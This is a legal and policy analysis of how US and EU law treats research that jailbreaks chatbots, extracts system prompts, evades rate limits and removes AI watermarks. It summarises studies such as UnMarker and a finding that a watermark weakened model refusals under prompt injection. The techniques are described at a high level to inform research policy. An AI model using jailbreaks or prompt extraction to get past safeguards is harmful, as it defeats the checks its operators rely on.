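The law requires the Register to consult NTIA before recommending exemptions. On 24 September 2024, NTIA advised her to grant the AI research exemption, although it agreed with her about most of the techniques.

| Technique | Register's view | NTIA's view |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a login system | Could be circumvention | Could be circumvention |
| Opening a new account after a suspension | Not circumvention | Not circumvention |
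| Waiting or changing internet address to avoid a rate limit | Probably not circumvention | Probably not circumvention |
| Using a jailbreak prompt to reveal a system's hidden instructions | Probably not circumvention | Circumvention |

NTIA objected especially firmly to treating the opening of a new account after a suspension as circumvention, because that could turn ordinary disputes between websites and their users into DMCA cases, possibly criminal ones.

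The disagreement was about system prompts, the hidden instructions a company writes for its chatbot. These may be pages long, and copyright could protect them. The company may also train the chatbot not to reveal them. NTIA reasoned that this training controls access to the instructions, so using a jailbreak prompt to extract them is circumvention.

Kevin Li of NTIA had asked about a similar case at the hearing. Geiger agreed that it would be circumvention if the hidden information was a protected work. Taylor compared jailbreak prompts to cheats in a video game, which change how the game behaves without unlocking it. Englund declined to give an opinion because he thought there was too little evidence.

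Perlmutter replied only that jailbreak prompts, as the supporters had described them, were unlikely to involve circumvention. NTIA's example deserved a fuller answer because it identified a work that copyright might protect and a safeguard that kept people from reading it. But the example covers only part of jailbreak research. Many of the studies in the record tried to make chatbots produce content such as hate speech or malware, and a chatbot's newly written answer is not an existing work that a safeguard kept people from reading.

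NTIA also took the researchers' fears more seriously. It argued that breaking a company's terms may carry a much lower penalty than violating section 1201, so the DMCA could deter research that a contract already forbids. Register Perlmutter had accepted a similar argument in 2021, when the security research exemption lost its condition that researchers obey other laws. This time she replied that the researchers' statements were too vague and included no examples of abandoned work.

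NTIA and Perlmutter also differed over whether researchers should need permission. The supporters' draft covered tests on someone else's system only if the owner or operator had agreed. NTIA wanted to drop that condition because most of the researchers had no such agreement. Perlmutter would have had "significant reservations" about letting people circumvent controls on servers they had no right to use. Large numbers of test queries cost the company money, and she thought this might affect its ability to offer free or cheap services.

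As a fallback, NTIA suggested reading the existing security exemption more broadly, so that a biased or harmful output could count as a "security flaw". Perlmutter declined, since nobody had asked to expand that exemption and the evidence concerned different uses. The broader reading would not have helped most of these researchers, because they lacked the operator's permission.

### A refusal or a clarification

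The Librarian of Congress adopted no exemption for AI research. But Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office denied that this was a judgement on the research itself, telling IPWatchdog that "it simply is not within the scope of 1201".

The Hacking Policy Council had asked for such a statement as its second choice. According to NTIA, it requested "an affirmative declaration" in its written comments if the Office decided that the safeguards were not access controls. Geiger also said at the hearing that having this in writing would be "an excellent thing." On that view, the ruling was useful because researchers could show it to a company that threatened them with the DMCA.

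In one respect the Register's reasoning is more useful than the exemption would have been, because an exemption would not have covered tools. If a guardrail is not an access control, the ban in section 1201(a)(2) on tools for circumventing access controls does not apply, because it uses the same definitions. A researcher who publishes a program that writes jailbreak prompts could therefore rely on that reasoning.

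The ruling still gives researchers little protection. Perlmutter repeatedly limited her conclusions to the evidence in front of her, and a court would not have to follow them. The AI companies that might bring a claim had not publicly agreed with her. The proceeding also concerned only access controls, so she did not decide whether a guardrail might fall under section 1201(b), which bans tools for defeating measures that protect a copyright owner's rights. Taylor thought guardrails might resemble copy controls, but he wasn't sure. A filter that stops a chatbot from printing song lyrics would be a plausible example, and a program built to defeat it would be riskier to publish than one built to test for bias.

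A researcher can also show an exemption to a nervous university lawyer in a minute, while explaining why a rejected petition works in the researcher's favor takes much longer.

The ruling is therefore most useful to people who open new accounts or work around rate limits, because the Register and NTIA agreed about both. Someone who extracts a system prompt has less protection, and all three groups can still lose their accounts.

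### What the ruling implies for watermark tests

None of the safeguards in Proposed Class 4 was a watermark, but the Register's reasoning supports the view that removing a watermark is not circumvention under section 1201(a), because someone who rewords a text to remove its watermark could already read the text.

The ruling is more directly relevant to the detector. Suppose a researcher with a valid account submits thousands of altered passages to find out which ones the detector still flags. Under the Register's reasoning, spacing out the requests to stay under a rate limit or opening another account after a suspension would not be circumvention, but breaking into the company's server to copy the secret key could be.

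An independent tester who cannot get access to Anthropic's text detector might borrow the login of a friend at an eligible organisation. Most of the district court decisions that Perlmutter cited suggest that this would not violate section 1201. It could still break the terms of service, and the tester would also have to consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

Perlmutter could blame the companies' control of their services because the researchers' methods did not fit the DMCA's definitions. But if a new law banned removing watermarks, the experiment itself would be prohibited, even if the researcher worked on a private computer and never needed a company's detector. The DMCA's exemption procedure could not lift such a ban.

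### The tenth proceeding

Perlmutter invited the researchers to apply again in the next round if they could show that section 1201 was obstructing their work. That round, the tenth, is now under way. Petitions were due on 24 August 2026, and on 28 October the Copyright Office published a notice sorting the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) summarises the notice but names only one of the ten classes, Class 8, which concerns software repair, so it is unclear from the summary whether any class covers AI research. Supporters must submit their first comments and evidence by 7 December 2026. Opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March.

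If none of the ten classes covers AI research, supporters will probably have to wait for the following round, whose exemptions would begin in October 2030. If one does, they will need better evidence than they had in 2024. They would have to identify a technique that bypasses an access control, and NTIA's example of the system prompt is the obvious candidate. They would also need a researcher who can describe abandoning a project because of section 1201, and not just because of a company's terms of service.

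## Published attacks on AI watermarks and content credentials

While the Copyright Office was deciding whether AI researchers needed an exemption, other researchers were removing AI watermarks and publishing the results. Some had permission and others worked independently, and the watermarks they attacked included Google's and Meta's. Related research has found a camera that signed fake pictures as genuine, and evidence that a watermark can change how reliably a model refuses harmful requests.

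### A contest with permission

In 2024 a group of academics, most of them at the University of Maryland, ran "Erasing the Invisible", a contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They gave contestants watermarked images and asked them to remove the marks without spoiling the pictures. Anyone could enter, and the contest's website, Erasing the Invisible (2024), advertised $7,000 in prizes. In one track the organisers kept the watermarking methods secret, as companies often do. In the other they labelled each image with its watermarking method.

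The contest drew 2,722 submissions from 298 teams, according to Ding, An and colleagues in *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”*. On average, the top five teams in the two tracks removed the watermarks from at least 89 per cent of the images while keeping the quality high. In *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, the winners reported removing 95.7 per cent of the watermarks. A casual user would probably do much worse than these teams.

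The music industry's SDMI challenge had also invited attacks, but it required prize-winners to keep theirs secret. The NeurIPS organisers asked leading teams for their methods and code only to check that they had not cheated, and invited the winners to give a talk. Human judges chose the final winners because a contestant can fool an automatic measure of image quality. Afterwards Ding and colleagues released the images, scoring software and results, so anyone designing a new watermark can test it in the same way. The US National Science Foundation's repository lists the agency as a sponsor of *A technical report on “erasing the invisible”*. A federal ban on removing watermarks could therefore have applied to federally sponsored research.

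### Independent tests of image watermarks

*UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2024) describes a program that removes watermarks from images without any information about how the watermarks work. The paper passed peer review for the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. According to the University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, the program succeeded more than half the time on images from different AI models, including images with Google's SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature watermarks. The university's account does not mention permission from either company.

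The United Nations University's *UnMarker the AI tool that exposes the fatal flaw in deepfake defense* reports that detection of SynthID fell from 100 per cent of images to about 21 per cent, and that the watermark that held up best was still detectable in 43 per cent. Waterloo's announcement that the program can remove "any" AI image watermark therefore overstates the result, at least for individual images. A watermark that survives 43 per cent of attacks would still expose many fakes, but nobody could treat a missing watermark as a sign that a picture was real.

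Kassis and Hengartner put UnMarker's code on GitHub, and other researchers have since tested it. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) compared several versions of UnMarker with a newer attack on one watermark. The best version left 18 per cent of the marks detectable, against 56 per cent for the newer attack. But without one particular step, UnMarker removed fewer marks than the newer attack, and the researchers criticised the original paper for not adequately explaining why the step helped. It would have been hard to discover how much that step mattered from a written description alone.

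The attack has also helped people design defences. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) describes a watermark intended to withstand UnMarker. Its designers needed a working attack to test it, and public code saves such teams from rebuilding one. People who want to pass off fake pictures as real can use the same code. Kassis answers that if his team can work out an attack, "so can malicious actors". This is a stronger reason to publish the weakness than to publish the code.

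UnMarker can remove a watermark without a detector, but researchers still need one, usually the company's own, to check whether the removal worked. *MarkNull* (2026) tested SynthID on 20 images from Google's Imagen 3 model and used Google's Gemini chatbot to check for the watermark, because Google has not published the detector's code. SynthID withstood one attack but suffered a "catastrophic failure" under more advanced ones. The researchers stayed within the limits of Google's interface and said they would disclose their findings to the company.

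Twenty images are too few for a precise estimate. Even if an attack removed the watermark from all 20, the true survival rate could be as high as 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. *MarkNull* also describes itself as the first study of how well a commercial image watermark resists removal, which is hard to reconcile with Waterloo's earlier statement about SynthID.

*Hide&Seek* (2026) reports a new removal attack that the team says it never used on a live commercial service. The team described this as an ethical precaution and did not mention legal fears, so the paper is not evidence of a chilling effect. But without such a test, the public doesn't learn how well the watermarks now in use would resist the attack.

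Text watermarks raise the same problem. Omidi, Dong and Wang, in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, report that they can completely break SynthID-Text, the method behind Claude's watermark, and they have published their code. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, warn against assuming that results for a published method also apply to a company's product. Anthropic says its watermark survives light editing but not a complete rewrite, and tests of the published method show the same. Outsiders cannot tell how much editing would defeat Claude's own detector, because Anthropic has not disclosed the settings.

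### Nikon's signed fakes

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software for its Z6III camera that let photographers attach Content Credentials to their pictures. Nikon offered the service mainly to media organisations and others who need their pictures to be trusted. A week later, Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025) carried a report by a reader known as Horshack, who had found a way to make the camera put a valid signature on a picture it should not have signed.

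Horshack seems to have published the flaw without telling Nikon first. When a forum user wondered whether the company knew, Horshack, posting as snapsy (2025) in *Z6III Firmware 2.00 now available*, replied that two photography sites had asked Nikon for comment. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and had suspended the service by the next day. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users* reported that the company later announced it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Other people use these digital documents to verify a camera's signature.

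The suspension stopped new users from installing certificates, but existing users could keep signing pictures if they didn't connect the camera to Nikon's cloud service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Online checking tools also continued to accept pictures from cameras whose certificates Nikon had revoked. C2PA's software includes code that can check for revocation, so the problem was partly in tools that Nikon did not control.

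A false credential can do more damage than a missing one, because a newspaper might trust the camera maker's signature and publish a fake picture. Horshack's report led Nikon to act within two days, but every Z6III owner could learn from it how to exploit the flaw before Nikon had a chance to respond. The harm was probably small because the service was only a week old. Disclosing a flaw this way would be harder to defend if newsrooms had relied on the system for years.

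### Watermarks and refusals

A watermark can have side effects even if nobody attacks it. On 17 September 2026 Lasso Security, which sells security products for AI systems, published *The Provenance Tax*, a comparison of six models with and without SynthID-Text. The paper reports that the watermark changed whether models refused harmful requests and weakened refusals under prompt injection, an attack that inserts hostile instructions into the material a model reads. When the models acted as agents, the watermark changed which software tools they used and what instructions they gave those tools. The effects varied with the model and the watermark's secret key.

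An average can hide changes like these. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests without the watermark. With it, the model answers ten requests it used to refuse and refuses the ten it used to answer. It still refuses 90, but its response to 20 requests has changed. Lasso therefore counted individual changes as well as totals. On some models, adding the watermark changed behaviour more than adjusting the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are.

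Lasso used a version of SynthID-Text designed to leave the quality of each response unchanged, but Nemecek and colleagues explain that this kind of guarantee covers only a single response. If a company always uses the same key, a model's repeated answers to the same question become more alike. A model that would normally refuse a request nine times out of ten might then refuse it more often under one key and less often under another.

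Any change in a model's random numbers will alter some of its answers, so a test of a watermark must check whether it alters more of them than chance would. Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on two downloadable models and found that it affected prose no more than a new random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices. On programming tasks, the watermark lowered one model's score by three points and had no measurable effect on the other's. This doesn't contradict Lasso's result, because a watermark could make refusals less reliable without making prose worse. But Lasso has a commercial interest in security worries, so other researchers should repeat its test before anyone treats the watermark as a general danger.

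Neither team could run this comparison on Claude, because users cannot switch off its watermark and outsiders therefore have no unmarked version of the same model. Anthropic could settle the question by releasing matched sets of marked and unmarked answers, as Nemecek and colleagues recommend.

### Which bans would have applied

| Research | Act ban on removal | Tool ban | Terms of use | Did others need public code to check it? |
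|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing the Invisible | Yes, unless the organisers' consent was a defence | Yes, for removal programs that teams supplied | Contest rules allowed the attacks | No, the organisers checked the leading teams' code privately |
| UnMarker | Yes | Yes | Possibly, for use of a company's generator or detector | Largely yes |
| Nikon | Only if the ban also covered forgery | Possibly, if instructions counted as a tool | Would depend on Nikon's terms | No, they needed the camera and the instructions |
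| Lasso Security | No, unless switching off a watermark counted as removal | Probably not | Would depend on the models' licences | Code or exact settings would help |

The contest would be easy to defend under the DMCA, because the organisers supplied the images and invited the attacks. A new law might not recognise consent, or might require it from the company that designed the watermark. Following the contest's anti-cheating rule could also violate a strict ban on removal tools, because the leading teams had to give their removal programs to someone else.

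UnMarker is the clearest example of research that both bans would cover. If an exception applied only to the experiments, other teams would have to rebuild the attack from the paper before they could check it or design a defence against it. Allowing researchers to share code privately would solve part of this problem.

Horshack did not remove anything, so a ban only on removal would not apply. A broader ban on tampering with provenance marks might apply, and so might a ban on tools if a court accepted the record industry's old argument that a written description can be a tool. The DMCA would be less of a threat because section 1202(a) requires intent and there is an exemption for security research on one's own devices.

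Terms of use matter most for tests like the one in *MarkNull*, which Google could have ended by closing an account.

### No known legal threats

There appears to be no public record of a legal threat against a researcher for removing an AI watermark or defeating content credentials. Nikon responded to Horshack by suspending its service. When a developer published code for attacking SynthID in April 2026, Google said the developer's claim was untrue, according to techyes' *Google synthid ai watermarking system reverse engineered* (2026).

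After a developer released a tool meant to remove Claude's text watermark, the lawyer Lilian Edwards considered the risk of a lawsuit in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (August 2026). Edwards concluded that the developer had not broken the EU's AI Act, because the Act's marking duties apply only to providers of AI systems. Anthropic's consumer terms might apply, since they forbid users to bypass the company's "protective measures", but Edwards doubted that Anthropic would want the bad publicity of a suit.

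Edwards also considered Britain's Computer Misuse Act, which makes it a crime to make or sell certain hacking tools. She thought a watermark remover was probably not one of them and that prosecutors would struggle to prove the necessary intent. Under official guidance, prosecutors should also consider whether a prosecution would be in the public interest, a safeguard meant to reassure security researchers. A company bringing a civil suit would not have to follow that guidance.

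The lack of known threats might mean fears about watermark research are exaggerated. Hundreds of people entered the NeurIPS contest, and Kassis and Hengartner released a working program and promoted it through their university. Felten's team, by contrast, had removed even code-like descriptions from its first paper before it received any threats.

But companies have had little legal basis for threats, since neither the DMCA nor the EU's AI Act clearly forbids removal. The lack of threats is therefore weak evidence of what companies would do if they could sue under a direct ban. Some threats may also have stayed private.

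The recent research is more useful as a baseline. If public contests and code releases became rarer in countries that banned watermark removal but continued elsewhere, that would be stronger evidence of a chilling effect than the surveys of security researchers have provided.

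## The COPIED Act in the US Senate

The US Senate's *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2025), which its sponsors call the COPIED Act, would restrict the removal of AI watermarks without requiring any link to copyright infringement. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, introduced the bill as S. 1396 on 9 April 2025, with the Republican Marsha Blackburn and the Democrat Martin Heinrich. For most people, removing a provenance mark would be illegal only if it served an unfair or deceptive practice. Large online platforms would face a stricter ban, and the bill's only research exception is for them. Independent researchers would have to rely on the fact that they are not deceiving anyone.

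### Which marks the bill covers

The removal bans protect "content provenance information", which section 3 defines as "state-of-the-art, machine-readable information documenting the origin and history" of digital content. Content Credentials fit this definition well. A text watermark like Claude's fits less clearly, because it indicates only that Claude was probably involved and records no history.

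The bill also separately defines "watermarking" as embedding hard-to-remove information in content to verify such things as where the content came from. It uses that word in its sections on standards and research but not in the removal bans, and Section 4 lists watermarks and content provenance information as separate things people might tamper with. A defendant could therefore argue that the bans don't cover watermarks. A court would more likely treat a watermark as one way of attaching provenance information, but the sponsors could have settled the point by naming watermarks in the bans.

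The "state-of-the-art" condition is also odd. If a student can remove a mark in an afternoon, the student's lawyer could argue that the mark is no longer state of the art and that the law therefore doesn't protect it.

Section 6(a) of the bill would require companies that supply tools for making AI content or creative works to let users attach provenance information. This requirement would start two years after the bill became law, but the bans on removal have no such delay. The bill would not make AI companies mark everything they generate. If a user attached provenance information, the company would need reasonable security measures, as far as technically feasible, to ensure that others could not easily remove it. A company can hardly know whether it has met that standard unless someone tries to remove the information.

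### The two removal bans

Section 6(b)(1) forbids anyone to knowingly remove, alter, tamper with or disable provenance information "in furtherance of an unfair or deceptive act or practice" in or affecting commerce. The bill doesn't define that phrase, which comes from the law that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, already enforces. Under that law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

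A laboratory test of a watermark normally does neither, so section 6(b)(1) is a fairly mild act ban. "Knowingly" clearly applies to the removal, but it is less clear whether a person must also know that the removal will help to deceive someone.

Section 6(b)(2) applies to "covered platforms", which are websites and apps available in the United States with at least $50 million in annual revenue, or at least 25 million monthly users for three of the previous twelve months. They may not remove provenance information, whatever their motive, and the ban does not mention a knowledge requirement. It would affect the many social platforms that discard metadata when people upload files. The definition lists social networks, video sites and search engines as examples, but other large websites could qualify. It probably includes the chatbots of the biggest AI companies.

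The research exception applies only to this second ban. A covered platform is not liable if it removes provenance information for a purpose "necessary, proportionate, and limited" to research "to enhance the security of the covered platform". The exception does not mention universities, independent researchers or testing firms, or research meant to improve the marks themselves.

According to the Senate Commerce Committee's official summary, *The Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2025), the bill prohibits removal "with a limited exception for security research purposes". The summary leaves out the deception requirement and the fact that only platforms can use the exception. A university lawyer who read only the summary would think the ban much broader than it is, and might advise researchers to rely on an exception that does not cover them.

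The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Cantwell, Blackburn, Heinrich Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Increase Transparency, Combat AI Deepfakes*, also says the ban applies to "anyone". It adds that no current law prohibits removing provenance information, which overlooks section 1202 of the DMCA.

### Using marked works commercially

Section 6(c) is aimed at companies that train AI on other people's work, but it could also apply to some robustness tests. It forbids anyone to knowingly use a marked work for a commercial purpose to train an AI system or generate AI content without the owner's express, informed consent. The user must also follow the owner's terms, including any payment terms. The same rule applies to a work whose mark someone has unlawfully removed, if the user knows or should know about the removal.

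Paraphrasing is the clearest problem. A tester who asks a second model to rewrite a marked article is using the article to generate AI content. Section 6(c) has no research exception, and it applies even if the tester deceives nobody. Training a detector on marked photographs could break the same rule, since the ban covers training any system that uses "artificial intelligence or an algorithm".

Attacks on image watermarks may carry less legal risk. The bill counts altered content as AI content only if algorithms have "significantly modified" it, and a good attack changes a picture as little as possible. A tester could argue that the picture is essentially the original even after the watermark is removed.

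Testers could avoid most of the risk by using material that no human wrote or drew. Section 6(c) protects only "covered content", meaning digital versions of works of authorship as copyright law describes them. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 that such works need a human author (Giella, 2026, *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*). The bill makes this less clear by defining AI-generated content to include "works of human authorship" that algorithms have wholly generated, which is hard to make sense of.

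University research would usually fall outside section 6(c) because it has no commercial purpose. But the bill does not define "commercial purpose", so a company-funded study might lead to a dispute. Fair use would not clearly be a defense, because section 6(c) creates liability outside copyright law. Section 8 preserves the rights of copyright owners but does not mention the rights of people who use their works.

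### Who could sue

The FTC could enforce the whole bill, and a violation would count as breaking an FTC rule, which can bring civil penalties. The FTC would have only its usual jurisdiction, which generally excludes nonprofit universities but not the people who work for them.

State attorneys general could sue for injunctions, damages and restitution on behalf of their residents. They would normally have to notify the FTC first, and they could not sue a defendant over a violation while the FTC was already pursuing it.

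Private parties could also sue under section 7, but only if they owned a work of authorship with provenance information attached. An AI company could not sue just because someone had defeated its watermark. A company in Verance's position with Felten would need to own one of the marked works, or persuade an owner, a state or the FTC to act.

The financial risk would also be lower than under the DMCA, because a private plaintiff could recover compensation for actual losses but no fixed sum per violation. Stripping marks from files on a private computer might cause no loss. Legal fees would still be a risk, since a plaintiff who won could recover reasonable fees from the researcher, and the bill does not provide for a winning researcher to recover theirs.

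S. 1396 has no criminal penalties of its own. It also does not ban removal tools, so researchers could publish removal code without having to fit it into an exception. The bill does not cover forgery either, because it bans only interference with existing provenance information. Someone who made a camera sign a fake picture, as Horshack did with the Nikon, would be adding information to a picture that had none.

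### Research the bill would support

Other sections of the bill call for the kind of work that removal bans can discourage. Section 5 would have the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, run a research programme on the robustness of watermarks, provenance information and detectors. Section 4 calls for guidelines for evaluating detection tools, including by red-teaming, which the bill defines as structured adversarial testing.

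Section 4 would also establish prize competitions, run with the National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, for detecting and labelling AI content and for defending marks against tampering. A contest like Erasing the Invisible rewards attackers, but NIST could reasonably argue that defences have to be tested against attacks. The bill sets aside no money for the research or the prizes, so Congress would have to fund them separately.

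Neither section protects testers. A researcher with a NIST grant would face the same removal bans as anyone else, and a company competing for a prize would still need consent under section 6(c) to generate new versions of other people's marked works.

### Four examples

The bill would allow a doctoral student to generate 1,000 watermarked passages, have a second model reword them and publish the share that escaped detection. The student would be removing the watermarks knowingly, but section 6(b)(1) would not apply because the student would mislead nobody. Section 6(c) would not apply either, because the student would have no commercial purpose and the passages probably have no human author.

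A more realistic experiment might carry legal risk. If the student posted pictures with their watermarks removed on a social network under a false name, to test whether the network would label them, some users would mistake them for real photographs. A state attorney general could call that a deceptive practice, although the student could reply that the experiment had nothing to do with commerce. Posting only to accounts that the research team controls would greatly reduce the risk.

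An AI company might pay a testing firm to attack its image watermark and give the firm 5,000 watermarked pictures that customers made. The company asked for the test, so nobody is deceiving it. But the firm is working for a commercial purpose, many of the pictures may include the customers' own artwork, and some attacks use an AI model to redraw the picture. If the redrawn pictures differ significantly from the originals, section 6(c) requires consent from every customer who owns an original.

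The AI company's permission would not be enough unless it owned the pictures. The company might point to a clause in its terms of service, but a customer who never noticed it could hardly have given informed consent. The firm would do better to ask for 5,000 newly generated pictures, even if they were less like the ones customers make.

A large video site that wanted to test Google's SynthID watermark would be in a more difficult position. Its engineers might strip the watermark from 2,000 AI-generated clips on a private server and delete the clips afterwards. Because the site is a covered platform, it could violate section 6(b)(2) by doing this, even if it deceived no one.

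The site would have two possible defences. First, section 6(b)(2) ends with the words "cannot be accessed by users of the platform". If those words qualify the whole ban, it doesn't cover private copies, but they more naturally qualify only the last item on the list, which is separating the information from the content. Second, the site could use the research exception if it relied on SynthID to catch fake videos, since knowing when the watermark fails would make the site more secure. That argument would be weaker if the engineers wanted to publish a comparison of several companies' watermarks or help Google fix SynthID. The site might also have to explain why it needed 2,000 clips rather than 200.

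The bill would therefore give engineers at the largest platforms less freedom than a student to do this research, although they have some of the best data and equipment for it. Company lawyers would also review their plans, and might stop a project before it began if they read the exception cautiously.

The last example is a hobbyist who writes a watermark remover, tests it on personal files and puts the code on GitHub for free. Without a tool ban, publishing the code is not itself a violation, and anyone who uses the program to deceive people is responsible for that deception. The FTC could argue less directly that releasing the program was an unfair practice and that the hobbyist's own test removals furthered it. It would then have to show that the injury to consumers outweighed benefits such as letting other people check how well the watermark works.

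The FTC would have a much better case if the hobbyist advertised that the remover could make AI pictures pass as genuine photographs. Its case would also be much better if the hobbyist ran the remover as a paid website, because the hobbyist would then be removing marks for customers and might also violate section 6(c) by using an AI model to do it. The FTC could probably pursue some sellers of this kind already, since it has long argued that supplying others with the means of deception is itself deceptive.

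### Supporters and critics

Eighteen organisations endorsed the bill in the sponsors' press release. Most represent performers, songwriters, record companies, broadcasters or newspapers, though Public Citizen is a consumer group. None represents security researchers or AI developers. The RIAA, whose lawyer threatened Felten in 2001, called provenance requirements "a fundamental building block" for enforcing creators' rights. The National Music Publishers' Association welcomed the prospect of "recourse when those labels are tampered with".

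Supporters have good reason to want a ban on deceptive removal. A news photographer gains little from a signed credential if a website can remove it and present the picture as someone else's. The deception requirement lets the bill cover many such cases without banning tests.

The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, objected to an earlier version of the bill in *COPIED Act of 2024*. It argued that section 6(c) would override fair use while courts were still deciding whether AI training qualifies, and that the resulting liability would slow the development of new models. It also warned that the removal ban could discourage parody and satire. This last objection is weaker than it looks, because the critique leaves out the ban's deception requirement, and a parody that people recognise as a joke deceives nobody. The think tank did not discuss security research.

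The same three senators introduced the earlier version, the U.S. Senate's *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2024). The law firm Mintz (2024) thought it unlikely to pass in that Congress, and it lapsed without becoming law. The senators reintroduced it in 2025 with section 6 unchanged, including the research exception, even though by then the Copyright Office had heard AI researchers describe their fear of liability and nearly 300 teams had entered the NeurIPS contest.

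### A wider AI bill and a rival

On 18 March 2026 Blackburn released the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that Roll Call (2026) described as a sweeping national standard for AI. Title XIV of the draft repeats both removal bans, the platform exception and the rule on commercial use from the COPIED Act.

*TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, an outline from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, could mislead researchers in much the same way as the committee's summary. It mentions a ban on removal but not the deception requirement or the research exception. It names the FTC and the states as enforcers, although the draft also lets private owners sue.

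A rival bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026), S. 4915, treats researchers differently. Senators Brian Schatz, John Curtis and Mark Warner introduced it on 24 June 2026. It would require AI companies to label what their systems generate, and it covers audio, video and images, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images* (2026). Several of the music and acting groups that endorsed the COPIED Act also support this bill.

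| | COPIED Act | AI Labeling Act |
|---|---|---|
| Must AI companies mark content? | Only if the user chooses | Yes |
| May ordinary people remove marks? | Yes, unless it furthers an unfair or deceptive practice | Yes, but not knowingly distribute unmarked AI content for profit to help circumvention |
| Tool ban | None | Yes |
| Exception for outside researchers | None | Yes, for good-faith robustness tests |
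| Can an AI company sue over its own mark? | Only if it owns the marked work | Yes, if the violation harms it |
| Money a private plaintiff can win | Actual losses and legal costs | Up to $2,500 per act or tool, or up to $25,000 per violation |

The AI Labeling Act, a rival bill, has an exception that would let a researcher acting in good faith "circumvent, remove, add, or tamper with" a disclosure to test how robust the disclosure or a detector is. The COPIED Act has no such exception, but this one would help researchers less than it seems to, because the AI Labeling Act does not generally forbid individuals to remove marks. It forbids offering certain removal tools to the public, and the exception does not mention making or sharing tools.

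A researcher who published removal code would therefore have to show that the tool ban did not apply. Two of the ban's three tests require intent to deceive or a likelihood of deception. The third requires only that the tool have little other commercial or expressive purpose and that someone promote it for removing marks. A GitHub page that accurately describes a watermark remover might meet that test. The same page would not raise this problem under the COPIED Act.

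### Prospects

S. 1396 has made little progress. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on the day Cantwell introduced it, and the official record, govinfo (2025), showed no further action when last updated in February 2026. The only cosponsors were Blackburn and Heinrich. Giella still listed the bill among the current Congress's copyright proposals on 26 November 2026. That Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and S. 1396 and the AI Labeling Act will lapse unless they become law by then. Blackburn's draft would also need a sponsor to introduce it in the new Congress.

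The COPIED Act's rule on AI training may be a bigger obstacle to its passage than its removal bans. Giella reports that in March 2026 the White House urged Congress not to interfere with the courts' decisions on whether training on copyrighted works is fair use. In September the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI on that question. Section 6(c) of the bill would make much of that training unlawful without consent, whatever the courts decided. The sponsors could drop Section 6(c) and keep the removal bans. Dropping it would also remove the main risk to paid testing firms.

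## The EU code of practice and the Claude text watermark

The American bills are still proposals, but since 2 August 2026 AI providers in the European Union have had to mark what their systems generate. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires this of providers but does not forbid anyone to remove the marks. The rules on removal are in a voluntary code of practice, and companies that sign it pass those rules on to their users by contract. This arrangement had its first large test in August, when Anthropic announced a text watermark for Claude and, within days, developers released programs to remove it.

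### The duty to mark

Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be effective, robust, reliable and interoperable (able to work with other companies' systems), as far as this is technically feasible given the cost and the state of the art. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the exceptions, which cover systems that only assist with standard editing, systems that leave the user's material substantially unchanged, and uses that the law authorises against crime.

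Providers of systems already on the EU market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000.

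Since the law requires watermarks to be robust, a researcher who shows that one is easy to remove may also be producing evidence against the company that uses it. The company can answer that no better method was feasible. A regulator needs independent tests to judge that answer, but the company has a financial reason to discourage such tests.

The voluntary code explains how providers can meet the duty. The European Commission published it on 10 June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) separates measures that signatories "will" take from those it only recommends. Signatories must carry out the "will" measures, and the regulators who enforce the AI Act monitor whether they do. Signing is not conclusive evidence that a company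 complies with Article 50(2).

The code currently requires both signed metadata and a watermark for pictures, sound, video and formatted documents, because neither is good enough alone. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is sufficient, and it is required only for text longer than 200 tokens.

### Measure 1.2

Measure 1.2 of the code has one rule on removing marks and another on supplying the means to remove them. The rule on removal covers only metadata. A signatory must prohibit "the intentional removal of or tampering with metadata markings" by its customers or anyone else. It can put this prohibition in its usage policy, its terms or the system's documentation. If it releases the system under an open-source licence, it need only mention the point in the documentation as good practice.

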